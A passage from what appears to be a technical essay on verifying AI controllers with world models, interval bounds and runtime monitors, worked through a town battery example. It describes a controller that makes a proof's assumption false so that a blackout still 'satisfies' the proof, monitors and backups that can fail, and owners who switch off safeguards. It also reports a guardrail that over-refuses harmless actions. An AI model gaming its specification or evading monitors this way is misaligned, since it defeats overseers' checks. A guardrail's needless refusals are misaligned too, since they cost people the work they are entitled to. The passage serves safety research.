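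A controller can also break the assumption its proof depends on. Many proofs have the form "if demand stays below 13 MW, there is no blackout". *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) shows that a controller can satisfy such a statement by making the "if" part false. Suppose the town's controller also sets the evening price of electricity and cuts it to sell more, which pushes demand to 14 MW. The town has a blackout, but the proved statement is still true. To prevent this, the modeller has to give a range for demand that holds whatever the controller does, or a separate range for each action.

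### A ceiling on harm compared with doing nothing

ARIA's first thesis gives an example of a specification that is harder to bound than a blackout. In simplified notation, it requires

$$\Pr_{\omega \sim \Omega}\big[\,\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}_{\text{AI}}(v,\omega)\ \text{and not}\ \text{Harmed}_{\text{nothing}}(v,\omega)\,\big] < 10^{-4}.$$

Here $\omega$ stands for everything unknown, such as the weather and equipment faults, and $v$ is a person. The world model runs twice with the same $\omega$, once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing. A case counts only if somebody is harmed in the first run but not in the second. This comparison is reasonable because a battery controller isn't to blame for harm from a storm that would have cut the line anyway. ARIA's thesis of May 2026 still uses a limit relative to doing nothing as an example of what its specifications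 should express.

Whether a controller passes can depend on what "doing nothing" means. The town's demand exceeds the line's capacity every evening, so if doing nothing means leaving the battery idle, the town has a blackout every evening. A controller that sells the whole charge every afternoon also leaves the town with one every evening. It harms nobody who would otherwise have been unharmed, so the probability in the formula is zero and the controller passes. Under the definition in the appendix to Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, however, an event causes harm if the outcome is worse than a default level and some alternative would have led to a better one. If the default is an evening with the lights on, and the alternative is to hold back a reserve, selling everything causes harm. Somebody still has to choose the default, and the paper presents the definition only as a starting point.

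Modellers usually overestimate harm to be safe, but overestimating harm in the do-nothing run hides harm that the AI causes. The verifier therefore has to assume as much harm as the model allows in the AI run and as little as it allows in the do-nothing run, while keeping the same $\omega$ in both. If a storm cuts the line on one evening in 1,000 and the calculation draws the weather independently for each run, it counts nearly every storm in the AI run as harm by the AI. The result is then ten times the ceiling, even if the controller did nothing wrong.

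Even with a shared $\omega$, we cannot learn from data how the two runs are linked, because each evening happens only once. Suppose "do nothing" now means keeping the town's old manual schedule, and a household loses power on 1% of evenings under the schedule and on 1% with the AI. If these would be the same evenings, the AI never harms the household by ARIA's measure. If they would always be different evenings, the AI harms it on 1% of evenings, a hundred times the ceiling. In general, if the probability of harm is $p$ with the AI and $q$ without it, ARIA's measure lies between $\max(0, p-q)$ and $\min(p, 1-q)$. When harm is rare in both runs, the upper end is $p$. An engineer who knows nothing about the causes of harm therefore gains nothing from comparing the runs, and has to show that the total probability of harm with the AI is below 1 in 10,000.

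The same problem arises in any Markov decision process (MDP). Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that many causal models usually fit the same transition probabilities but give different answers for what would have happened under another action. Earlier methods chose one of these models. Lally and colleagues calculate the tightest bounds that hold for all of them, put the bounds into an interval MDP and look for the policy with the best worst case. The bounds have explicit formulas, so the method works on large MDPs. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the approach to transition probabilities that are themselves uncertain. These methods can bound a comparison with doing nothing, but they cannot make the bound narrow when the causes are unknown.

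### What a wider range cannot repair

The town's demand model can safely leave out the weather, or any other factor, only while that factor affects blackouts through demand alone.

Suppose the line carries only 9 MW on hot evenings. With demand at 13 MW, the shortfall is 4 MW, and the town needs 8 MWh instead of 6. Demand is still within its range, but the proof that a 6 MWh reserve is enough no longer holds. Widening the demand range to 14 MW would cover this case because it produces the same shortfall. But an engineer would have to know how heat affects the line to be sure that 14 MW is enough, and could then put the line's capacity into the model instead.

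Other omissions remain however wide the range is. Charging the battery too fast overnight might start a fire, but a model with only charge and demand has no state for a fire, even if it allows any demand from 5 to 20 MW. If the engineers have translated "nobody comes to harm" as "no blackout", a policy that burns down the battery building but keeps the town's lights on satisfies the specification.

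In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) describes a warehouse delivery robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and the robot has never encountered one. Widening the model's range of worker positions would not add forklifts to it. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified, with local estimates of the model's error that are updated as the robot collects data. This seems a sensible default for places the robot has rarely visited. It would help less with a hazard in the main corridor that the sensors don't record, because the robot would have plenty of data there and no sign that anything was missing. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the idea.

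Learned models can also lose variables that were in their data. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may lead to the same reward predictions but differ in something the agent needs to know to choose safely. Training a model to support good performance doesn't require it to keep that difference, and adding uncertainty to its predictions doesn't restore the lost information. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) lists missing variables, omitted relations and wrong structure as sources of uncertainty, and concludes that any safety claim should stay conditional on the model's assumptions. The 2024 definition of guaranteed safe AI includes no test for whether a modeller has found every relevant effect.

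### An allowance for the model being wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the worry about inaccurate models partly with a formula. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ in each step, for $n$ steps. If a policy provably meets the specification in the model, it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

They call this a very simple example, and it shows how quickly small errors add up. With $\epsilon$ = 0.0001, the guarantee falls as follows.

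| Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety | If a step is one evening | If a step is one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 3 months | under 2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 2.7 years | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 27 years | 2.8 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 274 years | 28 hours |

To keep the risk from model error below 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 steps, $\epsilon$ would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

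The formula counts every error in the model as a disaster, so 0.37 is not an estimate of how safe the system is. Most errors are harmless. For example, demand of 10.9 MW is outside the town's range but makes the evening easier. The remaining 0.63 is the probability that the model goes wrong at some point, after which the proof no longer covers what happens.

The formula can also be too optimistic. It requires the chance of an error in each step, given no error so far, to be at most $\epsilon$. Suppose a component is certain to fail on exactly one of the next 10,000 evenings, with each evening equally likely. Seen from today, the chance of failure on any one evening is 0.0001, so $\epsilon = 0.0001$ looks right, but the chance of getting through all 10,000 evenings without a failure is zero. An engineer who knows only these chances can subtract their sum from 1 to get a lower bound of $1 -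 n\epsilon$ on the chance of no failure, which is also zero here.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a more exact version for Markov chains, which are Markov decision processes without a choice of actions. They require that whatever move one system makes, the other can match it with a probability at most $\epsilon$ lower, and that the matched states look the same and can go on matching each other. Over $k$ steps, the two systems' probabilities for any sequence of observations then differ by at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. If a verifier proves that the risk in the model is at most $c$, the real risk is at most $c + 1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. Some systems reach this bound, so it can't be improved without knowing more about the system. Bian and Abate also show that under a looser definition of closeness, which other researchers have used,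 the difference can reach 1 within two steps however small $\epsilon$ is.

The allowance is a crude bounding model in which nature can send the system straight to harm with probability up to $\epsilon$ in every step. The recursion from the previous section gives the same number for this model. Like any other bound, $\epsilon$ has to hold in the real system, and an engineer who left fires out of the model has probably left them out of $\epsilon$ as well.

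Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but they reduce the accumulated error only if somebody uses the pauses to find and correct errors in the model. Otherwise, a hundred approvals for 100 steps each, at 0.99 per approval, multiply to the same 0.37.

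### Monitoring the assumptions

Engineers can check some assumptions while the system runs, and ARIA's first thesis singles out the claims that a safety proof relies on. The most developed method for this is Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex, which is for systems that combine software with physical motion. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes how a theorem prover turns the verified model into a formula in ordinary arithmetic before deployment. While the system runs, a monitor puts two successive measurements into the formula, which is true only if the model allows the change from the first to the second. If the formula is true, the safety proof also covers the new state.

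For the battery, the formula would require that demand lie between 11 and 13 MW and that the charge have fallen by the amount the line couldn't supply. Step 4 of the transfer argument assumed that the model contains everything the town does, and the monitor replaces part of that assumption with a check on what the town has just done. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies ModelPlex to robots because every model deviates somewhat from the real machine. The robot stops when the monitor detects a deviation.

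A monitor needs something safe to switch to. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller runs until a safety condition is at risk, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. ARIA's thesis describes a version for black-box controllers. Before each action, the verifier must show that a backup controller could very probably still bring the system to safety. If it can't show this in time, the backup takes over at once, following the recovery path that the verifier proved one step earlier. For the town, the backup would stop all sales. With 7 MWh in the battery and a required minimum of 6, the verifier would let the AI sell 1 MWh but not 2.

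This works because the verifier can refuse a command before it has any effect. However, *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that a monitor detects a false assumption about the world only through its physical effects, by which time the damage may be permanent. Suppose the battery holds 6 MWh when the peak begins at 6 p.m., and demand turns out to be 13.5 MW. The monitor reports the violation immediately, but a backup that can only stop sales will still fail, and the battery will be empty at about 7:43. The town gets through the evening if a factory can cut its use by 0.5 MW straight away, or by 1 MW if it needs an hour's notice. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a worse case, in which the controller has already taken an unsafe action by the time the monitor detects the broken assumption.

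Having time to respond therefore matters as much as detecting that an assumption has failed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers state, for each assumption, which signal they will watch and how often, what reading means the assumption has failed, what the response is and by when, and who has the authority to resolve the matter. It also recommends watching for slow changes, such as a safety filter that steps in more and more often. Monitoring suits slow changes well because they leave time to respond. For example, a battery that loses capacity a little faster than the model allows gives weeks of warning.

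Some assumptions give no warning at all:

- **Probabilities.** As with the cold snaps in the first section, a year of records may well look normal even if demand above 13 MW has a true chance of 1 in 1,000 per evening and the model allows only 1 in 20,000.
- **Comparisons with doing nothing.** The town never lives through the evening in which the AI did nothing, so no sensor can check that half of ARIA's specification.
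- **Variables that nobody measures.** A monitor for charge and demand may report that all is well while the battery overheats.
- **Shared faults.** If the charge gauge reads 2 MWh too high, the controller, the monitor and the backup all make the same mistake. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that one failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback.

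The backup's own proof also depends on a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues address this with the example of a self-driving car, which cannot simply shut down on the road. Its backup system has a smaller specification to meet and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. In effect, the backup can use wider bounds because it has less to achieve. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) reports that systems built on general-purpose AI models typically have neither a certified region of operation nor a verified backup.

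A backup also interrupts the robot's task each time it takes over. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes four responses, in order, for when no action passes the check: stop, reverse to the last state that had a safe option, search again for a plan, and call a human operator. The robot can use the stop only within the conditions for which its engineers verified the braking. The paper also recommends that developers report how often a robot uses each response alongside its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful.

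## How fast do bounds widen, and what does tightening them cost?

Part of a bound's width comes from real uncertainty. The town's demand range runs from 11 to 13 MW because nobody knows exactly how much electricity people will use. The calculation adds more width, which can grow at every step until the verifier rejects even careful policies. Engineers can remove much of this extra width, but doing so takes more computing time, reduces performance or requires additional assumptions.

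### Counting the same unknown twice

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges by combining their ends. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. It gets −1 by subtracting the largest possible $x$ from the smallest, as if they were two different numbers. This is called the dependence problem, and it is also why interval arithmetic gave −5 to 5 for the one-installer program when the exact answer was 0.

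Suppose the battery holds between 6 and 7 MWh, and the controller sells 20% of the remaining charge every hour. An engineer writes the new charge as $c - 0.2c$. After one hour the true range is 4.8 to 5.6 MWh, but interval arithmetic gives 4.6 to 5.8, because it subtracts the largest sale from the smallest charge and the smallest sale from the largest charge. The calculated range widens by a fifth every hour, even though the true range narrows by a fifth. After five hours the true range is 1.97 to 2.29 MWh, and the calculated range is 0.89 to 3.37. If the specification requires at least 1.5 MWh at that point, the verifier rejects a safe policy.

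Writing the new charge as $0.8c$ solves the problem because $c$ then appears only once. This works for one formula, but in a large model the same unknown affects a result through many calculations, and nobody can rewrite them all by hand.

### Putting a new box around a turned one

In a model with several variables, the wrapping effect is a second source of extra width. Interval arithmetic stores one range per variable, so it always represents the set of possible states as a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the system rotates that box, the calculation has to enclose it in a larger box that is aligned with the axes.

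When a square is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it is √2 times as wide. The next turn starts from that larger square and multiplies the width by √2 again. After eight turns, the original square is back where it began, but the calculated one is 16 times as wide. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* uses the same rotation to show that the excess can grow exponentially.

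Rotations of this kind are common in engineering. After a disturbance on a power grid, for example, frequency and power flow swing back and forth, each driving the other. In a well-designed grid the swings die away, but the calculated range may still grow. Suppose each 45-degree turn also shrinks the square's width by 10%. After 100 turns, the true square is less than a thirty-thousandth of its original width, but the calculated one is about 30 billion times its original width, because it grows by a factor of 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27, at every turn.

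*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) gives the general condition for systems that repeatedly multiply their state by a matrix $A$ and add a constant. The exact values converge if the spectral radius of $A$, the factor by which repeated multiplication eventually stretches or shrinks things, is below 1. The intervals may still diverge, particularly if removing the minus signs from $A$ raises its spectral radius above 1. The minus signs let one variable's error cancel another's, and interval arithmetic loses that cancellation. In the example, the spectral radius is 0.9 with the minus signs and 1.27 without them, so the true square shrinks while the range calculated for it grows until it is useless.

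### When an observation widens a probability

More data should narrow a bound, and usually does. With credal sets it can have the opposite effect, which statisticians call dilation.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. Independently of the coin, an event $E$ happens with probability $q$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. An observer who sees both reports only whether they agree, where heads agrees with "$E$ happened" and tails agrees with "$E$ did not happen".

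Before the report, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2. The probability of the report "agree" is also 1/2 whatever $q$ is, since $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$. After that report, the probability of heads is

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{\tfrac12 q}{\tfrac12} = q.$$

If $E$ was certain to happen, the coin must have landed heads, and if $E$ was impossible, it must have landed tails. Since $q$ may be anything, the probability of heads now lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The report "disagree" gives $1-q$, which has the same range, so the observer's report removes the precise probability either way.

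Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe this as a uniform loss of precision and note that it conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result. Someone with a single probability distribution never expects to lose by looking at free information before a final decision, but someone who judges by the worst case may. For example, suppose a ticket that pays £1 on heads costs 40p. Before the report, the expected gain is 10p, so a buyer who judges by the worst case buys the ticket. After either report, the lower probability of heads is 0, so the same buyer refuses it and would have done better not to hear the report.

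Dilation can occur here because the model allows a link between the coin and the report. The two are independent only if $q$ is exactly 1/2. If engineers could show that $q$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of heads after the report would lie in the same range.

The effect matters for a verifier that works backwards through time, as the recursion for interval MDPs does. If $q$ can take a different value after each report, the probability of heads is maximized by setting $q = 1$ after "agree" and $q = 0$ after "disagree". The upper probability of heads is then 1, even though the coin is known to be fair. This is an extreme case of the looseness of rectangular sets. A verifier that holds $q$ fixed across reports gets $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$.

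One way to avoid this is to judge a whole policy in advance. "Buy the ticket whatever the report" has an expected gain of 10p for every value of $q$, so it passes the worst-case check. But the buyer then has to keep to the policy after the report, when a new worst-case check would reject the purchase. This is a problem for the designs in the previous section that check again before every action, because a new measurement could make the check fail even though the danger hasn't changed.

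### Better shapes

The usual fix for the first two problems is to store more information than a box does. Affine arithmetic writes every quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. The battery's charge becomes $6.5 + 0.5e$. Selling 20% of it removes $1.3 + 0.1e$ and leaves $5.2 + 0.4e$, which is exactly 4.8 to 5.6 MWh because the charge and the amount sold contain the same $e$.

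This also handles rotation. The set of states that such expressions describe is a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides that the computer stores as a centre and a list of directions. A rotated square is a zonotope, so it doesn't have to be enclosed in a new box. *DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package* runs the same two-variable system with interval and affine arithmetic, starting with each variable between −1 and 1. After five steps, the bounds on the two variables are ±3.09 and ±2.19 with interval arithmetic, and ±0.72 and ±0.38 with affine arithmetic. The interval boxes grow at nearly every step, even though the system is contracting.

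Zonotopes reduce wrapping, but their list of directions grows as the model runs. If a model has 10 variables and each gains a new unknown at every step, the zonotope has about 10,000 directions after 1,000 steps. Each new step has to transform all of them, so the total work grows with the square of the number of steps. Engineers limit this growth by merging the smallest directions into a box, which brings back some of the wrapping.

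Another option is to tilt the box to fit the turned set. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* compares versions built on standard matrix decompositions. With $d$ variables, one decomposition takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, and moving the box forward one step takes on the order of $d^2$. Over $n$ steps, a method that decomposes a matrix once therefore takes about $d^3 + nd^2$ operations, and one that does so at every step takes about $nd^3$. With 100 variables and 1,000 steps, the second formula is about 90 times as large as the first.

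A Taylor model can represent a curved relationship as a polynomial in the unknowns plus a small interval that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. For example, when $x$ is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds $x(1-x)$ by multiplying two ranges from 0 to 1, which gives 0 to 1. A Taylor model can instead write $x$ as $\tfrac12 + e$, with $e$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The expression becomes $\tfrac14 - e^2$, whose exact range is 0 to 0.25.

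However, polynomials get long quickly as variables are added. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 210 coefficients in 6 variables, 10,626 in 20 variables and about 4.6 million in 100. Taylor models would be practical for the town's battery, but not for a national grid with thousands of variables unless engineers first broke it into parts.

### Splitting the range

A simpler remedy is to cut the range of an unknown into pieces, calculate a bound for each piece and take the worst. This needs no new kind of arithmetic, and the resulting bound is still sound. For $x(1-x)$, whose true maximum is 0.25, the bounds improve as follows.

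| Pieces per unknown | Upper bound | Pieces in total with five unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 10 billion |

With one unknown, each tenfold increase in computation removes about nine-tenths of the bound's remaining excess width, but with five unknowns the same improvement takes 100,000 times as much. This is the main reason verifying a detailed model takes so much computation.

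Engineers can avoid much of the work by splitting only where a coarse model causes trouble. The method is counterexample-guided refinement:

1. The verifier checks the policy in a coarse model.
2. If it finds a path to harm, the engineer's software replays that path in the detailed model.
3. If the detailed model allows the path, the danger is real as far as the model goes, and the policy needs to change.
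4. If not, it was a false alarm. The software splits the state that made the false path possible, and the verifier tries again.

In the battery example, the coarse model from the previous section divides the charge into eight bands of 1 MWh. The battery starts the evening in the 6–7 MWh band and, with demand at 13 MW, delivers 1.5 MWh in each of four half-hours. This takes 6 MWh, so the town does not lose power. But the coarse model allows the charge to drop from the 6–7 band to 4–5, then to 2–3, then to 0–1, after which the battery runs out. This happens because the model allows the charge to be at the bottom of its band at each step, even if it could not have got there from the previous band.

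Replaying the path shows that the charge after the first half-hour is at least 4.5 MWh, so the software splits the 4–5 band at 4.5. The verifier then finds another false path, through the 3–4 and 1–2 bands. The charge after three half-hours is at least 1.5 MWh, so the software splits the 1–2 band at 1.5, and the policy passes. The final model has ten bands, whereas cutting every band in half would have given sixteen. The difference is small with one variable, but ten variables with sixteen bands each would give about a trillion states.

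Refinement can remove only the looseness that the coarse model added, because each round relies on a detailed model to replay the path. If the detailed model itself gives demand as a range of 11 to 13 MW, further splitting can't show whether demand can actually reach 13 MW.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a different way to limit the computation. Engineers would divide a system into components, specify what each component may assume about the others and what it must guarantee, and verify each separately. With four components of 16 states each, a verifier must consider 64 states if it can handle the components one at a time, but 65,536 combinations if it can't. Each guarantee is itself a bound that must hold for anything the neighbouring components are allowed to do, so a loose guarantee from one component loosens the bounds that can be proved for the next. Dalrymple and colleagues also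 note that many AI components have no formal specification to start from, and they point to methods that infer such guarantees automatically.

### How far verification tools have come

The clearest public comparison of tools that trade computing time for tightness is an annual contest in verifying neural networks. Typically, a tool must prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in some range. The network multiplies and adds its inputs thousands of times, so dependence appears throughout the calculation, and the tools combine better shapes with splitting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams took part, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers ran the tools on cloud machines of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before they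 saw the final tests. These rules make the comparison fairer, because nearly any sound method gets tighter with more computing or with tuning to the particular problem.

We can learn little from the contest about how hard it is to verify a world model. Its tasks concern only what a network computes from its inputs. A proof about blackouts also has to follow the battery, the line and the weather over many evenings, and the network's output at one step affects its input at the next. Errors that are harmless in a single pass can then accumulate, as they did for the turning square.

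Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees take a great deal of specialised labour, even for fairly simple properties of software, and they hope AI systems will do most of it. A system that interacts only with a theorem prover could search for proofs without acting on the outside world, and the prover would reject any wrong ones. This would reduce the human labour, but checking billions of pieces would take just as much computation unless the AI also found an argument that needed less.

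They also want engineers who stop a calculation early to know what guarantee they have. On their scale of verifiers from 0 to 10, Level 8 is the lowest that gives what they consider a strong guarantee. A Level 8 method has a formula for how much of the space it has covered after a given time. At Level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is sound whenever the user reads it.

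### Paying in performance or in assumptions

Sometimes the extra width comes from a worst case that could actually happen, rather than from the calculation, but that case requires many unlikely things to happen together. Covering it means performing worse every day to guard against an event that may never occur.

The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a compromise in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). In robust optimisation, a planner looks for the best decision that works for every value in a range. Bertsimas and Sim added a budget, written $\Gamma$, for how many of the uncertain quantities may take their worst value at once. If no more than $\Gamma$ of them deviate from the forecast, the plan is certain to work. If more do, it may fail, but the probability is limited. Suppose that $n$ quantities vary independently of one another, each symmetrically around its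 forecast. The probability that the plan fails is then at most

$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}.$$

The town can use this to set its reserve. Suppose it has 100 neighbourhoods, each with a forecast demand of 0.12 MW, and each forecast may be off by up to 0.02 MW for the whole evening. The total forecast is 12 MW and the worst-case total is 14 MW.

| Budget $\Gamma$ | Demand covered | Reserve needed | Left to sell | Failure probability at most |
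|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 MW | 4 MWh | 4 MWh | 1 |
| 20 | 12.4 MW | 4.8 MWh | 3.2 MWh | 0.14 |
| 30 | 12.6 MW | 5.2 MWh | 2.8 MWh | 0.011 |
| 43 | 12.86 MW | 5.72 MWh | 2.28 MWh | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 14 MW | 8 MWh | nothing | 0 |

A budget of 43 meets the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 and leaves more than a quarter of the battery for trading, whereas covering the worst case would use the whole battery. The calculation also takes little compute. If the original planning problem is a linear program, the most common kind in industry, the version with a budget is one too, and standard software can solve it.

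The saving depends on demand varying independently between neighbourhoods, but cold weather raises it in all of them at once. If a cold snap on one evening in 2,000 pushes all 100 neighbourhoods to their maximum, demand reaches 14 MW and a reserve of 5.72 MWh runs out. The probability of a blackout is then at least five times the ceiling, even though every neighbourhood stays within its range. Adding the weather to the model as a shared unknown makes the plan sound again, but the reserve for cold evenings has to go back to 8 MWh.

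A budget narrows the bound by adding the assumption that demand in different neighbourhoods varies independently. Better shapes and splitting tighten the bound without such an assumption, so an engineer who needs a tighter bound should use them first, and then ask what evidence supports narrowing it further.

### Does a loose bound fail safely?

Dalrymple accepts that a verifier needs more computing time to find tighter bounds. He replies to doubts about scaling that a verifier can still find sound bounds in finite time, even for a model with infinitely many states. If the bounds are too loose to justify trust in a policy, nobody deploys it, so the project fails to produce anything useful but doesn't cause a disaster. He doesn't expect existing model-checking methods to be enough, and wants AI systems to help find proofs that are more varied than one large division of the state space.

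The argument is right about the proof, since an overly wide sound bound never leads the verifier to approve a policy that breaks the ceiling. But whether refusing a policy is safe depends on what happens instead. If the verifier rejects the battery controller, the town loses some trading income if the battery falls back to keeping a full charge for the evening, but has a blackout every evening if the battery is left switched off. Dalrymple and colleagues list an AI system that diagnoses patients and recommends treatment as one application. If its verifier blocks every treatment because it cannot rule out harm from any of them, some patients will get worse without treatment.

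*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much reward an agent loses by refusing actions in a small simulated game. The agent chooses among 10 actions, each described by 10 yes-or-no features. An action's average reward depends on how many of its features appear in a hidden list, which the agent has to learn as it plays. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, that counts as harm and the game ends. The actions with the highest average reward are therefore also the most dangerous, as can happen when a company's profits conflict with safety.

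A guardrail checks every action before the agent takes it. It considers a set of plausible hidden lists and rejects the action if the probability of harm under any of them exceeds a limit. $\alpha$ sets how plausible a list must be to be considered. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. With $\alpha$ near 0, it considered far more lists and rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. Raising the limit didn't help much, because the guardrail still overestimated the risk. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, its results were similar to those of a guardrail that averaged over the lists, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more.

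The proof behind the guardrail applies only at the most cautious settings. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so to be 95% sure that the true list stays in the set throughout the game, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The middle settings gave more useful behaviour, but the proof doesn't cover them. Bengio and colleagues name overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may keep classing harmless actions as harmful however much data the system collects. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help. Their game also penalises refusal only lightly. If the guardrail rejects every action, the game stops, and the agent loses only the rewards it could still have earned.

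People can also bypass a loose bound. Suppose the town's engineers use the 14 MW bound, which leaves nothing to sell, while the battery's owner believes that a reserve of 6 MWh is plenty. Selling the other 2 MWh would earn £160 a day, and a blackout would cost the owner £200,000. (These figures are invented too.) The owner gains on average by switching the safeguard off if the probability of a blackout without it is below 160/200,000, or 1 in 1,250. An owner who correctly estimates the risk at 1 in 2,000 would therefore profit from switching it off, even though that risk exceeds the town's ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

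Dalrymple's argument holds only if somebody prevents this. The town could make a blackout cost the owner £1.6 million, which would bring the break-even risk down to 1 in 10,000, or it could keep control of the gate. Neither would stop another company from selling a controller with no safeguard to a town that doesn't ask for one, and in its thesis of May 2026 ARIA already treats international agreement on a gatekeeper as less likely than before. The owner could also quietly press the engineers for a narrower range until the proof succeeds.

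## How can bounds be learned from data, and what must be assumed?

Narrowing a range requires evidence, and the most direct evidence is a record of past outcomes. Several methods turn such records into bounds with a stated confidence. They all assume that the future resembles the past in some particular way, and their guarantees no longer hold when it doesn't.

### Counting trials

Suppose the town's controller has run for $n$ evenings without a blackout. If every evening has the same probability $p$ of a blackout, independently of the others, the chance of having no blackouts is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% after 29,956 evenings. A town with about 30,000 evenings and no blackouts can therefore claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000. The 95% means that towns using this method make a false claim at most 5% of the time. Collecting that many evenings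 takes 82 years, and a town that has had one blackout needs about 47,400 evenings to make the same claim. Claiming a failure rate below 1 in 20 with the same confidence takes only 59 trials without a failure, a number that nuclear engineers use for their computer runs.

For a probability that isn't close to zero, such as the chance that demand exceeds 12 MW, a standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. With $n$ independent samples, the chance that the observed frequency misses the true probability by more than

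$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

is at most $\delta$. With 10,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.014. Halving it takes four times as many samples, and getting down to 0.0001 would take 184 million. The inequality holds whatever the true probability is, which makes it wasteful for rare events. After 10,000 evenings without a blackout it puts the risk below 1.4%, while the exact calculation puts it below 0.03%.

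Waiting 82 years is impractical, so the engineers might pool one year of records from 82 similar towns, which gives 29,930 evenings. But a cold front that crosses the region strains every town's battery at once. In the extreme case, where all the towns fail on the same evenings, the pooled record contains only 365 independent trials, and a year without failures shows only that the risk per evening is below about 0.8%. A simulator could produce 30,000 evenings in an hour, but the bound would then apply to the simulator rather than to the real towns.

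### Learning the intervals of a Markov model

An interval Markov model needs a range for every transition probability. Engineers can estimate all of them from a log of the system's behaviour:

1. For each state and action, count the visits, $N$, and how often each next state followed.
2. Divide to get a frequency for each next state.
3. Widen each frequency into an interval with Hoeffding's inequality, sharing the permitted error $\delta$ among all the transitions.
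4. Run the worst-case recursion on these intervals.

If the model has $m$ possible transitions, each interval extends $\sqrt{\ln(2m/\delta)/(2N)}$ to either side of the observed frequency. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval contains the true transition probability, and the recursion's upper bound on the probability of harm is then valid.

Splitting the allowed error among $m$ intervals widens them only slowly as $m$ grows, because $m$ appears inside a logarithm. A battery model with 10 states, 3 actions and 3 possible next states for each state-action pair has 90 transitions. With 10,000 visits to each pair and 95% confidence, the half-width is 0.020, compared with 0.014 for a single probability. With a million transitions it would be 0.030. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.999% widens the 90 intervals by only 43%. Collecting the data is harder, because 10,000 visits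 to each of the 30 pairs requires 300,000 decisions, or 34 years at one an hour.

Rare harm is the hardest thing to learn this way. If a blackout never followed a certain action in 10,000 visits, the exact calculation, with the error shared among 90 transitions, puts its probability below 0.00075. That bound for a single decision is 7.5 times the town's ceiling for a whole evening. Engineers therefore rarely learn everything from scratch. For example, they can write down an equation for the battery, whose charge falls by the amount it delivers, and use the data only to learn demand. This leaves fewer unknowns, but they must assume that the equation is right.

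The method assumes that each visit to a state draws the next state independently from the same probabilities. Suppose demand has exceeded 12.5 MW on 5% of evenings for ten years, which gives an interval of 2.8% to 7.2%. The town's households then install heat pumps, and the true figure rises to 15%. If the engineers add the new records to the old ones, the interval after another year is 3.8% to 8.1%. This interval is slightly narrower than the first, but the true value is far above it.

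### Ranges from past forecasting errors

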